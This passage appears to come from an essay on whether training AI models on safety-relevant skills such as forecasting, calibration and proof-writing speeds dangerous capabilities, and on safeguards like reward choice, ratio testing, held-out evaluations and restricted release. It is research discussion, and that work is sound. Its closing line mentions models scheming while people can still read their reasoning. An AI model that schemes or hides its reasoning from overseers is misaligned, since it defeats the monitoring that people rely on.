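The 1% estimate is a weak guide to targeted training today. It dates from soon after ChatGPT's release, when AI did much less AI research. It also covers side effects of work on safety problems, and there is more caution in the same argument about deliberately improving capabilities for safety's sake. Training a model to forecast or reason about concepts deliberately improves its capabilities, while training it to report its confidence honestly is much closer to the work the estimate covers.

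Opponents of a flexible approach also distrust the people who would apply it, because researchers under commercial pressure can persuade themselves that almost any improvement is good for safety. A stricter rule, under which projects aim for as little general capability gain as possible, would be harder to abuse. It would sometimes rule out a project with a large safety benefit, but developers would at least have to measure the capability gain before calling a project safe.

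### Possible safeguards

A developer can reduce spillover by choosing which tasks to train on and what to reward. Truthfulness, for example, combines accuracy, calibration and honesty (reporting what one believes). Accuracy is useful for almost any purpose, including AI research, so the developer would reward calibration and honesty instead. In forecasting, the developer could supply the evidence instead of training the model to search for it, since search skills probably spread further. The forecaster would then be less useful on its own, although a separate search tool could partly compensate.

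Some narrow skills could be valuable if AI became very good at them. Greenblatt and Stastny give the example of proofs in the areas of mathematics that a formal approach to AI safety would need. They don't think it generally makes sense for safety researchers to make AI broadly more useful, because success would clearly speed up AI progress. Training proof skills could still improve other mathematics and code, so it needs testing too.

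Before a trial run on a small model, a developer could set a limit on the ratio, such as the 0.5 from the example with equal values. But a small test can't measure the ratio precisely enough to show whether it is under the limit. Suppose the skill gains 10 points, the danger gains 2, and the danger's gain has a standard error of 3 points. The 95% range for that gain is about −4 to +8, so even if the skill's gain is exact, the ratio could be from −0.4 to 0.8. With a standard error of 1 point, the ratio's range is about 0 to 0.4, and the environment passes. The developer would also have to repeat the test as it scales up the model.

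Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the developer should also compare the trained model with others of similar general capability. In image recognition, models with higher accuracy also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, images unlike any they were trained on. But extending that trend to 100% accuracy gives an anomaly-detection score of only about 88%, where 100% means the model always ranks anomalies as stranger than normal images. Getting beyond 88% requires methods that improve anomaly detection at a given level of accuracy.

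Some tests of judgment should stay out of training. Greenblatt and Stastny suggest giving large resources and a set of forecasting questions to a model that has never trained on such questions, to see whether it works out how to forecast well. This would test how the model approaches an unfamiliar problem, so a developer that trains on forecasting can no longer use the test. For conceptual research, they suggest asking a model to reproduce or improve on unpublished work from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk. The model can't have learned the answers from public text, and researchers already know roughly what a good result looks like.

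A group could also restrict release by refusing to sell to the leading labs, offering only monitoring tools or giving access first to people working on defence, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It could decide before the research starts which findings to withhold, and ask outside critics to look for dangerous uses. Secrecy may not last, because a skilled team can sometimes reproduce a method from even a vague description. Publishing a model's weights gives up most control over its use, and Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that filtering the training data beforehand may remove only a small part of a dangerous skill.

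Restricting access to the training tasks suits some plans better than others. A forecasting system for governments can work without the leading labs having the tasks. But if the plan is for frontier models to take over safety research, those models need the skill, so their developers need the tasks or the method. An outside group would then have to rely on the labs' promises about how they use the tasks or method.

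A developer could also prepare the tasks and graders early but wait to train on them. In the main example, the skill has already gained 20 of its 30 points after two years, so adding the environment then still makes it good enough right away. Suppose spillover raises the danger's rate by 28% once training begins. If the developer trains at the start, the danger arrives after 2.5 years and the lead is 0.5 years. Waiting two years delays the danger to about 2.9 years and extends the lead to 0.9 years.

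Waiting also has risks. The developer might misjudge when the skill will be needed, or find too late that the environment doesn't work on a large model. Some supporters of early training also want models to improve at conceptual reasoning while people can still read most of the models' reasoning and catch any scheming.
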